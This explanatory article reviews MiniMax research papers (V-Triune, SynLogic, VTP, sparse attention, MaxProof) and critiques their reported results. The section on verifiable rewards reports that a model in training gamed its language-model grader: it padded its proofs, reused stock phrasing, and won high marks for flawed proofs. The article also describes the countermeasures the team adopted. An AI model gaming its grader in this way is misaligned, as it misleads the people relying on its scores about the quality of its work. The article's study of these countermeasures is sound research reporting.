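# MiniMax's research papers beyond its flagship model reports: V-Triune, SynLogic and MiniMax-Speech

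## What has MiniMax published besides its main model reports?

MiniMax is a Shanghai AI company. Yan Junjie, a former vice president at the research institute of the AI company SenseTime, founded it with Yun Yeyi and Zhou Yucong around the start of 2022. It sells access to its models and runs consumer apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI and the character chat app Talkie. By September 2025 its products had about 212 million users, including about 1.77 million paying users, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised US$619 million, according to an AFP story in SpaceDaily.

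MiniMax's flagship models are large language models: MiniMax-01 (January 2025), M1 (June 2025), the M2 series (from October 2025), M3 (June 2026) and M4 (December 3, 2026). MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights, the parameters that make up the model, some weeks after the launch, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

Besides the technical reports on these models, MiniMax's researchers write narrower papers, often with university colleagues. Some of this work is eventually used in a flagship model, and some is unrelated to any of them.

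### The papers, from May 2025 to June 2026

Three of the papers date from May 2025. MiniMax-Speech describes a text-to-speech model that copies a speaker's voice from a short recording. V-Triune trains vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and answer in text) on visual reasoning and object detection together. SynLogic generates logic puzzles for training language models. Hugging Face, the site where researchers share models and data, dates the SynLogic paper to May 26, three weeks before the M1 report. WebExplorer, from September 2025, describes a method for constructing hard web-search questions and training a model to answer them. MiniMax's own Hugging Face page lists the three May papers but not WebExplorer.

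In December 2025, Yao, Song and colleagues published *Towards Scalable Pre-training of Visual Tokenizers for Generation*, a paper on image generation. Most image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and a network called the visual tokenizer does the compressing and later restores the pixels. The team found that a tokenizer trained only to restore pixels leads to worse generated images the longer it trains. They therefore also trained theirs, VTP, to match images with captions and to fill in hidden parts of a picture. When they used ten times as much compute to train the tokenizer and left the generator's training unchanged, the generator's FID (Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images) improved by 65.8 percent.

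The two papers of June 2026 each describe a part of the flagship M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the computation that long inputs need. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the length. The new method adds a small index that scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and passes only 16 blocks to each group of attention heads. At a context of one million tokens, this cuts the number of attention operations per token by a factor of 28.4. Lai, Xu and colleagues measured smaller speedups on NVIDIA's H800 chips, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text.

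The other June paper, *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a search method for mathematical proofs. M3 writes 32 candidate proofs of a problem, grades them, repairs or rewrites the most promising over up to ten rounds, and chooses one by a knockout tournament. With this search, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problems, compared with 27 and 26 without it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an NVIDIA paper also from June, reports scores of 35 and 41 on the same two contests, using a comparable search that began with 128 attempts per problem.

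MiniMax also publishes research as blog posts, including a February 2026 post on Forge, its framework for training agents. Its research page lists these posts alongside two media generators from the summer of 2026, H3 for video and Music 3.0 for songs, and presents both as open models. MiniMax has also published developer tools, including a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside services. The server lets these applications use MiniMax's speech, image and video models.

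### What anyone can download

MiniMax's releases vary widely in how much they make available. Readers of the V-Triune or SynLogic paper can download what they need to repeat much of the work. MiniMax sells its speech model as a service, so outsiders can test the model but cannot inspect or retrain it.

| Work | Date | What is public besides the paper |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Speech | May 2025 | A test set; the model itself is a paid service |
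| V-Triune | May 2025 | Code, training data, model weights |
| SynLogic | May 2025 | Code for the generator, puzzle data, model weights |
| WebExplorer | September 2025 | Model weights |
| VTP | December 2025 | Code and model weights |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | June 2026 | Code for running it on GPUs; weights as part of M3 |
| MaxProof | June 2026 | The M3 weights that the search runs on |

The gaps in the table matter for anyone who wants to check a result. Yao and colleagues trained VTP on 277 million images from a public collection, DataComp-1B, but filtered that collection internally, so outsiders can run their tokenizer but can't train the same one. Chen and colleagues published the MaxProof algorithm, its settings and outlines of the prompts, but left out the prompts' worked examples and some formatting requirements. MaxProof's search may well be sensitive to both, because it depends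 heavily on how a model grades its own proofs.

M1 and M3 both have open weights, but M3's licence is more restrictive. M1 uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while M3 uses MiniMax's own. According to systems-analysis.ru, M3's licence requires commercial users to credit and notify the company, and to get its permission in advance if their product earns more than US$20 million a year. Those terms apply to anyone who builds on MaxProof with M3, the model its designers used.

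### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

V-Triune and SynLogic address different problems, but both train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ordinary training adjusts a language model's parameters to make a given text more likely. In this method, the model is given only a question and writes several answers. A program called the verifier checks each answer and returns a reward, and the training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the verifier compares the final number with the known one; for code, it runs tests; for a logic puzzle, it checks the answer against the rules. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write out worked solutions, because people can produce checkable questions much faster than good worked solutions.

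Some researchers avoid the restriction to things a program can check by using a language model as the verifier. MiniMax tried this while developing the M2 series. A proof in ordinary prose has no final number to compare, so the team had one language model grade another's proofs against a marking scheme. Scores went up, but the model was learning to write what its grader scored highly. MiniMax's blog post *MaxProof* reports that the proofs nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and that the share opening with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 percent. An independent grader gave low marks to a growing share of the proofs that the training grader had marked highly, and these false positives rose from 2.9 percent of the samples early on to 8.0 percent later.

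For M3 the team switched to three judges, removed stock headings and phrases before grading, and used the lowest of the three marks. Chen and colleagues explain that wrongly accepting a bad proof is worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model to produce more bad proofs, while a wrong rejection only loses one training example among many.

In their appendix, Chen and colleagues repeat a grading error that they seem not to have noticed, in a passage meant to expose bad grading. The problem, from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad, is whether a set of permitted moves can bring a certain enormous number of coins into the last of six boxes. The model answered yes, with a long and poorly supported argument, and the training grader gave it full marks. The independent judge gave it 0.05 out of 1 and held that the right answer is no, because a weighted count of the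 coins keeps the same remainder on division by 2011 whatever the moves. The correct answer is yes, and the remainder can change. One of the moves takes a coin out of a box and puts two into the next, which changes the count by 3 with the judge's weights of 1 and 2 for the first two boxes. The proof may still have deserved a poor mark, but Chen and colleagues present the judge's false verdict as their own. The error also makes their broader audit harder to rely on, because the same judge produced its main result, that only 17 percent of 30 proofs with perfect training scores were fully correct.

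A program that tests whether a grid of numbers obeys the rules gives the same result however confident the model's prose is. The program can still have bugs, and a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning or a guess.

### GRPO and the problem of equal scores

A reward alone does not determine how to change the model. If an answer earns 1 point, that might be a triumph on a hard question or routine on an easy one, and the training should respond more strongly to the first. Older methods handled this with a second network that learned to predict the reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and takes the group's average as the expectation. Each answer then gets a score, its advantage:

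*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, up to a limit for each update.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The total for the two right answers cancels the total for the six wrong ones, so all eight scores sum to zero.

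Other splits follow from the same arithmetic:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. In the first and last rows, the eight answers are all right or all wrong, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question, and the compute used to write and check the answers is wasted. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

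This happens often. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, all eight answers will be right in 43 percent of groups. At a 99 percent chance, the figure rises to 92 percent. Hard questions have a similar problem. At a 5 percent chance of success, 66 percent of groups contain no right answer. And as the model improves during training, questions that were useful at the start stop being useful.

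Continuous rewards avoid exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation erases the scale of the differences. If a grader gives seven proofs 0.70 and an eighth 0.71, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven wrong ones, even though the 0.01 difference may be noise. Chen and colleagues therefore discard any group whose standard deviation falls below a threshold. They had also removed problems that M2.7, the previous model, could already solve reliably. Their algorithm, CISPO, comes from the M1 report. It scores answers within a group as GRPO does but limits the updates differently. MiniMax used it again for M4.

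Both reinforcement-learning papers from May 2025 depend on the scores within a group being different from one another. V-Triune tightens the standard for a correctly placed box as training goes on, and SynLogic sets the difficulty of its puzzles to suit the model being trained.

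## Can one training run improve both visual reasoning and object detection?

In object detection, a model must give the coordinates of every object of a given kind in an image. Unlike a maths answer, which is either right or wrong, a predicted box may be off by one pixel or by a hundred. If a verifier rewards only perfect boxes, the model almost never receives a reward, but rewarding every rough box gives it little incentive to become more precise.

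In early 2025, most teams that used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models worked on either reasoning or perception. *One RL to See Them All* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) listed ten such models, none of which had trained on both maths and object detection. The team's own system, V-Triune, trains on both in a single run to produce models called Orsta. The team comes from MiniMax and two Chinese universities. By April 2026 they had revised the May 2025 paper, adding experiments and renaming the system's parts.

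### How V-Triune handles mixed tasks

V-Triune has three parts. The first is a data format in which each training sample has fields that specify which rewards apply and which verifier computes them, so one batch can mix geometry problems with street scenes.

The second part is the set of verifiers. One extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known answer. Another scores the boxes the model draws for detection and for grounding, which means finding the object that a phrase describes. In MiniMax's code repository, *One RL to See Them All* (2025), the verifiers run on a separate server that the training program calls over the network. The team built no verifier for reading text in images, so they kept only the text-reading samples whose answers a maths checker could handle.

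The third part logs results separately for each data source, which shows when one task gets worse even as the average reward rises.

| May 2025 name | Name in the revision |
|---|---|
| Sample-level data formatting | Sample-level reward routing |
| Verifier-level reward computation | Verifier-level outcome verification |
| Source-level metric monitoring | Source-level diagnostics |

### Problems the team found during training

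At first the team trained the whole model, including the vision encoder, which turns an image into features the language model can use. Detection performance collapsed after several dozen steps, whatever settings they tried. Judging by the logs, the likely cause was the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the parameters. Gradients were more than ten times larger when the encoder was trained too than when only the language model was trained. They also grew as they passed back through the encoder, and were 5 to 10 times larger in its first layer than in its last.

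The team therefore froze the encoder and trained only the language model. They don't know the root cause, but one of their guesses is that the language model was learning to rely on visual features that kept changing.

In V-Triune's May 2025 results, training both the vision encoder and the language model reached a peak of about 38.5 on MEGA-Bench, a broad test of vision-language models, compared with about 38 for training the language model only. MEGA-Bench scores alone gave no reason to freeze the encoder, even though object detection was collapsing when both were trained.

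A second problem came from the special tokens that mark where the software inserts image features in a vision-language model's input. The model sometimes wrote these tokens into its own answers, where there were no image features to replace them. When the training program processed an answer again to compute its probabilities, the text and features no longer lined up. The team now removes these tokens from the answers before that step.

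In visual maths, the wording of the instruction to reason step by step also affected accuracy and answer length, even when the meaning stayed the same. So for those problems, V-Triune picks at random from ten versions of that instruction and ten versions of the instruction on where to put the answer.

In the separate logs, the tasks also appear to improve in different ways. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, puzzle answers grew longer, and more of them contained words such as "wait" or "recheck", which the team counts as a rough sign of reflection. Detection answers settled at around 325 tokens and almost never contained such words. Ma and colleagues say they don't know what drives the gains in perception.

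### A reward that gets stricter

For boxes, V-Triune uses a standard measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for a perfect match. The reward is

*R* = IoU if IoU ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a threshold that rises during training. The team calls this Dynamic IoU. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10 percent of training steps, 0.95 for the next 15 percent, and 0.99 after that.

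Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the model predicts a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 95 × 100 = 9,500 square pixels and together cover 10,500, so the IoU is about 0.905. The reward for this prediction is also about 0.905 early in training, but zero later.

| Sideways error | IoU | Reward, first 10% of steps | Reward, next 15% | Reward, last 75% |
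|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 pixel | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0 |
| 5 pixels | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 pixels | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last stage, which takes up three quarters of the run, a box 100 pixels wide has to match the annotation to within about half a pixel, and one 400 pixels wide to within about two. Human annotators seldom draw boxes that exactly, so the reward in this stage may depend partly on matching an annotator's habits.

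In the revision, the team compared this schedule with fixed thresholds. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, boxes improved until the middle of training and then got worse. A fixed 0.99 also did worse than the schedule on images with several objects from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and on part of OVDEval, a harder detection test. The schedule and the fixed 0.99 use the same threshold for the last 75 percent of training, so the advantage must come from the easier start. That fits GRPO's problem with equal scores, since a very strict threshold at the start leaves many groups with eight zeros.

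### What is wrong with a loose threshold?

The failure of a 0.50 threshold is harder to explain. Ma and colleagues attribute it to "reward ambiguity", meaning that many coarse boxes earn similar rewards, so the model has little incentive to choose the best. But the formula already gives a reward of 0.90 for one box and 0.80 for a worse one, and GRPO can turn even a small difference in reward into a strong training signal.

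The explanation works better for groups in which one answer misses completely, where the stricter threshold does give a much clearer signal. Suppose the model predicts eight boxes: one misses, six coarse ones have an IoU of 0.80, and the best has 0.90. With a threshold of 0.50, the miss makes the standard deviation large. The best box gets an advantage of +0.69 and each coarse box gets +0.32, so training makes the coarse boxes more likely too. With a threshold of 0.85, only the best box gets a reward. Its advantage is +2.65, and each coarse box gets −0.38.

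It is uncertain whether this caused the decline. The team's direct evidence is a few pictured examples in which the predictions of later checkpoints (saved versions of the model) drift among several rough boxes around the object. These examples fit the explanation but don't rule out others.

The overlap reward in a rival system, *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), is more ambiguous. Every box with an IoU above 0.5 gets the same reward, so a box at 0.51 gets as much as one at 0.99. A separate reward for coordinates within 10 pixels of the true ones partly makes up for this.

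Other work confirms that the threshold matters, but the best value varies. *OPERA* (2026) describes a model that finds and outlines objects in video. With a threshold of 0.3, its training reward rose to about 0.75, but its finished outlines scored only 26.7 out of 100, because the model could earn rewards with boxes that were too large. The best of the three thresholds tested was 0.5, which scored 53.3, 32.3 points above the worst. In V-Triune, a threshold of 0.5 led to a late decline.

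Some teams use no threshold. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) uses a reward equal to the IoU of the final box plus a small bonus for valid formatting. Training was more stable with this reward than with one that had six components and 15 adjustable parameters. The experiment used a 4B model and 2,400 training examples and did not test a rising threshold, so it does not show whether V-Triune's schedule would have done better.

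V-Triune's team also tried adjusting the threshold to the model's performance. A controller raised it one step if enough boxes in the current batch passed and lowered it if too few did. With a target of 90 percent passing, the threshold stalled at about 0.85. With targets of 70 percent or less, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable. The team therefore kept the fixed schedule.

*MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had more success with medical images. Its rule raises the threshold only when, over a window of recent steps, the success rate is high and steady and the average IoU exceeds the threshold by a margin. The threshold starts at 0.3, never goes down, and stops at 0.8. On three medical datasets, this gave more accurate boxes than the paper's GRPO baselines. V-Triune's controller was cruder, since it reacted to single batches and could raise the threshold as high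 as 0.99, so its failure is weak evidence against adaptive schedules in general.

### The training data and starting models

The May 2025 paper describes 47,700 training samples from 18 datasets, covering eight tasks. About 27,100 are for reasoning (maths, puzzles, science and charts) and about 20,600 are for perception (detection, grounding, counting and reading text). The team removed multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answers. They also removed reasoning answers longer than 20 characters, because these are harder to check, and bounding boxes that filled more than half the image.

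The researchers then filtered the data by difficulty. For reasoning, they discarded questions that a 32B model answered correctly in all eight attempts, but kept those it never got right. For detection and grounding, they had a 7B model try each sample 16 times and kept the samples whose IoU rewards totaled between 2 and 10. The filtering removes many samples on which eight attempts would all get the same score, at least at the start of training.

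Training started from three models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, one 7B model and two versions of the 32B model released on March 21 and March 26, 2025. It ran on 64 NVIDIA H20 chips.

### Does mixing the tasks help?

The most direct test is in the revision, where the team trained one model on all eight tasks, one only on reasoning and one only on perception, for 60 steps each. The mixed model matched or beat both specialists on 5 of 10 benchmarks. Ma and colleagues' abstract says unified training "matches or outperforms specialist mixtures", but that is true for only half of the benchmarks.

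The mixed model got less training on each task than the specialists did, though. If each step used 1,024 prompts, as in the original experiments, 60 steps would go through the mixed data about 1.3 times, compared with about three times for the perception data alone. Coming close to the specialists despite this is a good result for a developer who wants one model that can do both.

An earlier comparison, in the May 2025 paper, gives weaker evidence. On MEGA-Bench the mixed 7B model scored about 37.5. Training on reasoning alone came within 0.3 points of that, and training on perception alone scored 0.7 to 1.0 points lower than the mix. The team used about 6,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the sampling error at that score is about 0.6 points if each question counts as right or wrong, and somewhat less when comparing two models on the same questions. Ma and colleagues call the gains "additive",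 but a difference of 0.3 points between the mix and reasoning alone is too small to show that.

### How much did the Orsta models improve?

The main results are on MEGA-Bench Core, a set of 440 varied tasks. These are the scores from the May 2025 paper:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.07 | 38.31 | +3.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, March 21 version | 11.87 | 25.94 | +14.07 |
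| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, March 26 version | 43.67 | 45.78 | +2.11 |

The 14-point gain that MiniMax advertises in its repository is the least informative of the three. The March 21 version had known problems with perception and output format, and scored far below the much smaller 7B model. Alibaba fixed these problems in a release five days later, which scored 43.67 without any V-Triune training. The March 21 version reached only 25.94 even after training. Ma and colleagues write that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and these results are consistent with that.

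The other two gains are more meaningful, but the way the team chose the final models probably inflates them. The team tested checkpoints on MEGA-Bench every five steps up to step 135, picked the final models by their scores, and reported those same scores. The best of 27 checkpoints tends to look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. The size of this bias is unknown, but it matters most for the 2.11-point gain. The team could have avoided it by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

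Orsta-7B scored 38.31, the highest of the similarly sized models compared, ahead of VL-Rethinker-7B (37.25) and InternVL-3-8B (36.48). Its lead over the reasoning-trained models comes mainly from higher scores in perception, information extraction and coding. MM-Eureka-7B, which was trained mostly on reasoning, scored slightly higher than Orsta-7B in maths (31.59 to 31.48) and science (37.25 to 36.91).

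Coding scores surprisingly rose even though the training data contained no coding task. Ma and colleagues write that coding improved little, but in their table it is the 7B model's largest gain, at 3.9 points. The better 32B model gained only 0.6 points.

On other benchmarks, the 7B model improved at both kinds of task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Orsta-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Visual maths | 67.50 | 72.50 |
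| COCO, single object | Detection | 35.02 | 42.83 |
| COCO, several objects | Detection | 59.59 | 63.36 |
| OVDEval | Detection from descriptions | 52.23 | 57.52 |
| CountBench | Counting | 71.69 | 82.28 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 55.11 | 56.05 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating items on a screen | 22.71 | 23.91 |

These results are better evidence than the MEGA-Bench scores that one run can improve both skills, because the team didn't use them to choose the models. The models give no confidence values for their boxes, so the COCO and OVDEval figures are averages over individual images and aren't comparable with ordinary published detection scores.

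Some results for the 32B models depend on the grader. When GPT-4o graded the answers on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, the March 21 version improved from 60.80 to 64.11 and the later version from 64.20 to 64.78. When a fixed rule graded them, the March 21 version fell from 37.11 to 34.67 and the later version from 39.22 to 38.00.

The text of the May 2025 paper also claims better results than its tables show in two places. Ma and colleagues write that MathVista scores rose by more than 5 percent at every size, but the better 32B model rose from 73.4 to 76.4, or about 4 percent. They also write that Orsta-7B beat 32B models at counting, but both untrained 32B models in their table scored higher, at 83.71 and 83.91.

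The small gain on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that learning to find objects in photographs does little to help a model find buttons and icons on a screen. In the revision, the team extended V-Triune to screen interfaces, and the score rose from 23.91 to 31.68, though the untrained 32B models had already scored about 50.

### Release and reception

MiniMax released the Orsta weights on May 25, 2025, two days after the paper, and released the code and training data on May 31. According to Hugging Face's *Orsta-32B-0326* page, the weights of the better 32B model have an MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

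Few people seem to be using the dataset and models. In March 2026, MiniMax's Hugging Face collection, *One-RL-to-See-Them-All* (2025), showed 164 downloads for the dataset, 35 for the 7B model, and 2 and 3 for the 32B models. These figures cover only about the previous month, so total use is higher. By July 2026, six models on Hugging Face linked to the paper, including MiniMax's own.

V-Triune's paper is a preprint with no known peer-reviewed version, while Liu and colleagues published VisionReasoner at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. There is no reliable count of V-Triune's citations. No other team is known to have used Orsta as a baseline, trained on its data or adopted its reward. The later work on IoU thresholds addresses the same problem but may be independent of V-Triune.

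Other projects have meanwhile trained models on a wider range of visual tasks. *OneThinker*, from the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, describes one model for question answering, captioning, grounding, tracking and segmentation in both images and video. The revised V-Triune paper discusses it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) had a reinforcement-learning stage with about 120,000 prompts from 113 datasets, covering chart reading, text recognition and locating items on screens, along with video, audio and text-only reasoning. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) instead uses several teacher models to train a single student, which writes its own answers to prompts from several domains and learns from the teachers' feedback on them.

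## Can logic puzzles generated by code teach general reasoning?

V-Triune's team took its training questions from existing datasets, while the SynLogic team, from MiniMax and two Hong Kong universities, wrote programs to generate new ones. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that logic is a building block of general reasoning, so training a model on puzzles should also make it better at other problems. Earlier projects had usually trained on a single kind of puzzle, but SynLogic covers 35 tasks, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, ciphers and scheduling problems.

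### How SynLogic makes a puzzle

The pipeline has six steps, which a small Sudoku can illustrate. The puzzle is a 4-by-4 grid in which each row, column and 2-by-2 corner block must contain the numbers 1 to 4.

1. Choose a task. The team picked well-known puzzles such as Sudoku, along with tasks from existing tests of language models. The creators of those tests had rarely published the programs behind them, so the team wrote its own.
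2. Find the settings that control difficulty. In Sudoku, one is the size of the grid.
3. Write a program that generates puzzles. For Sudoku, it could fill a grid according to the rules and then blank out some cells. Automatic checks confirm that each puzzle is correct and solvable.
4. Limit the difficulty, using the success rates of existing models as a guide.
5. Turn the puzzle into a written question. A template states the rules and presents the grid.
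6. Write a verifier that checks a model's answer.

Suppose the program produces this grid:

```
1 _ _ 4
_ _ 1 _
_ 1 _ 3
_ _ 2 _
```

The puzzle has two solutions. The second row can begin 3, 4 and the fourth row 4, 3, or the other way round. A verifier that checks the rows, columns and blocks, and that the six given numbers are unchanged, accepts both solutions, while one that compared answers with a single stored solution would reject a correct answer.

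The team generated new data for 33 of the 35 tasks. For the other two, Zebra Puzzle and ARC-AGI, it used existing public data.

### How hard should the puzzles be?

The team used two strong reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, to set the upper limit on difficulty. They chose the hardest settings at which either model solved a puzzle in at least one of ten attempts. They used ordinary chat models to set the lower limit, choosing the easiest settings at which those models succeeded between 0 and 50 percent of the time. If chat models solved most 4-by-4 Sudokus, for example, the team would start with larger grids.

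These limits reduce the number of puzzles that a model always fails or always solves, which give GRPO no training signal. But the limits depend on how well other models do, while GRPO's training signal depends on the success rate of the model being trained. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B-Base solved only 1.6 percent of SynLogic's hard validation puzzles. The team sampled 16 answers per puzzle. If the chance of a right answer were 1.6 percent for every puzzle, all 16 answers would be wrong for 77 percent of puzzles. The true share at the start was probably higher, because some puzzles are much harder than others.

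Some of those early failures may have been due to formatting. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and the model had marked off its reasoning and final answer in the required way, and 0 otherwise. A model can learn the format quickly, and accuracy did rise steadily during training.

The hard puzzles were too difficult for the 7B model, so the team made an easier version of the dataset. The model's accuracy still stayed at zero on eight tasks, which the team dropped from the easier version: Minesweeper, Wordscapes (a crossword), Object Counting, Arrow Maze, Norinori, Kukurasu, Space Reasoning Tree and Goods Exchange. That version ended up with about 16,000 samples from 27 tasks, compared with about 33,000 from all 35 tasks in the hard version.

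### Training on puzzles alone

Liu and colleagues first used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, to train two Qwen2.5 base models only on SynLogic puzzles. These base models had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table compares the resulting models with Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions and with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's written solutions.

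| Model | BBEH | KOR-Bench | BBH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 3.8 | 11.6 | 45.2 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4 | 38.6 | 62.7 | 6.3 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| SynLogic-7B | 8.0 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 3.3 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 4.5 | 45.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.5 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 82.2 |
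| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.2 | 66.6 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 94.3 |
| SynLogic-32B | 25.5 | 62.2 | 85.8 | 19.6 | 57.5 | 82.0 |

The first three columns are logic benchmarks, and the last three are mathematics benchmarks. KOR-Bench tests reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge. BBH and the much harder BBEH are collections of 23 tasks each.

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues highlight SynLogic-32B's lead over R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on BBEH, 25.5 to 19.2. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B leads on every other benchmark in the table, including by 53 points on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. They also claim that SynLogic produces the best logical reasoning "among open-source datasets", but they report no results for the same base model trained on a rival puzzle dataset, which they would need to test that claim.

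The 7B model's results are mixed even on logic. It beats Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on KOR-Bench and BBH but scores lower on BBEH (8.0 versus 12.4).

The large gains in mathematics are over base models, which are easy to improve because they haven't learned to answer questions. SynLogic-32B is clearly ahead of Alibaba's instruction-tuned 32B model only on AIME. It is equal on AMC and 0.2 points behind on MATH 500. That is still a good result for a model trained without maths problems, although several of the puzzles involve arithmetic. For example, in Cryptarithm the solver works out which digit each letter in a sum stands for.

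### Adding puzzles to maths and code

A developer is more likely to add puzzles to other training data than to train on them alone. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding them by training Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 35,000 maths and 9,000 coding samples, with and without 17,000 SynLogic samples, for the same number of steps.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Maths and code | With SynLogic | Change |
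|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | Logic | 18.5 | 28.6 | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | Logic | 58.6 | 65.0 | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 55.2 | 57.5 | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 34.5 | 35.8 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 39.5 | 40.7 | +1.2 |

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the two runs differ mainly in whether they include puzzles. The logic scores rose a lot, but the other three rose so little that chance could explain the gains. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 2.3 points is between four and five questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 1.3 points is less than half a problem. Averaging each score over several attempts removes some noise, but Liu and colleagues give no error bars.

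Even no change in maths and coding would be a useful result, though. If the training drew evenly on all the samples, about 28 percent of it went to puzzles instead of maths and code. The model's scores on maths and coding benchmarks still did not fall.

Much of the improvement in logic also came from maths and code. Training on these alone raised the base model's KOR-Bench score from 10.9 to 58.6, and adding SynLogic puzzles raised it by another 6.4 points. The puzzles accounted for a larger share of the gain on BBEH.

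In smaller experiments with the 7B model, the team mixed puzzles and maths problems in about equal numbers. After the same number of training steps, the mixed run did about as well in maths as a maths-only run and nearly 10 points better on KOR-Bench. Liu and colleagues call the mixed training more efficient because it used fewer maths problems, though it did not save computing. After equal amounts of maths data, the mixed run was ahead, but by then it had trained for about twice as many steps. A test with coding problems gave similar results.

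### How general are the gains?

Many of SynLogic's tasks come from the same families as the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used to test logic. Buggy Tables, Object Properties and Web of Lies, for example, are in both SynLogic and BBEH. The team checked that no generated puzzle was identical to a benchmark question. But a model that has practised thousands of Web of Lies puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, has an advantage on new ones that it may not have on other tasks. The paper doesn't give a separate score for the BBEH tasks with no counterpart in SynLogic, which would be a better test of general reasoning.

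The paper also overstates how well the mixed model compares with DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, another DeepSeek model, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed model matched or beat it on BBEH, KOR-Bench, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, but their table has no score for the DeepSeek model on BBEH or KOR-Bench. On the three benchmarks with scores for both models, the mixed model is ahead on GPQA Diamond (57.5 to 55.0), about level on LiveCodeBench (40.7 to 40.2) and far behind on AIME (35.8 to 47.0). The run without puzzles also scored slightly higher than the DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond, at 55.2.

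### Does puzzle training transfer in other teams' experiments?

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues tested the idea with different puzzles in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). They trained a 7B model on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no maths problems at any stage. They then counted how many of the 100 problems in OlymMATH-Hard, a difficult maths benchmark, the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

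The researchers chose this measure because an average score can rise either when the model becomes able to solve new problems or when it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. SynLogic's maths scores are averages or single attempts, so they can't separate the two.

The model solved 16 percent of the problems before any puzzle training. Training it to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger DeepSeek model raised that to 23 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles brought it to 29 percent, while a version with an extra reward for unusual correct solutions brought it to 36 percent.

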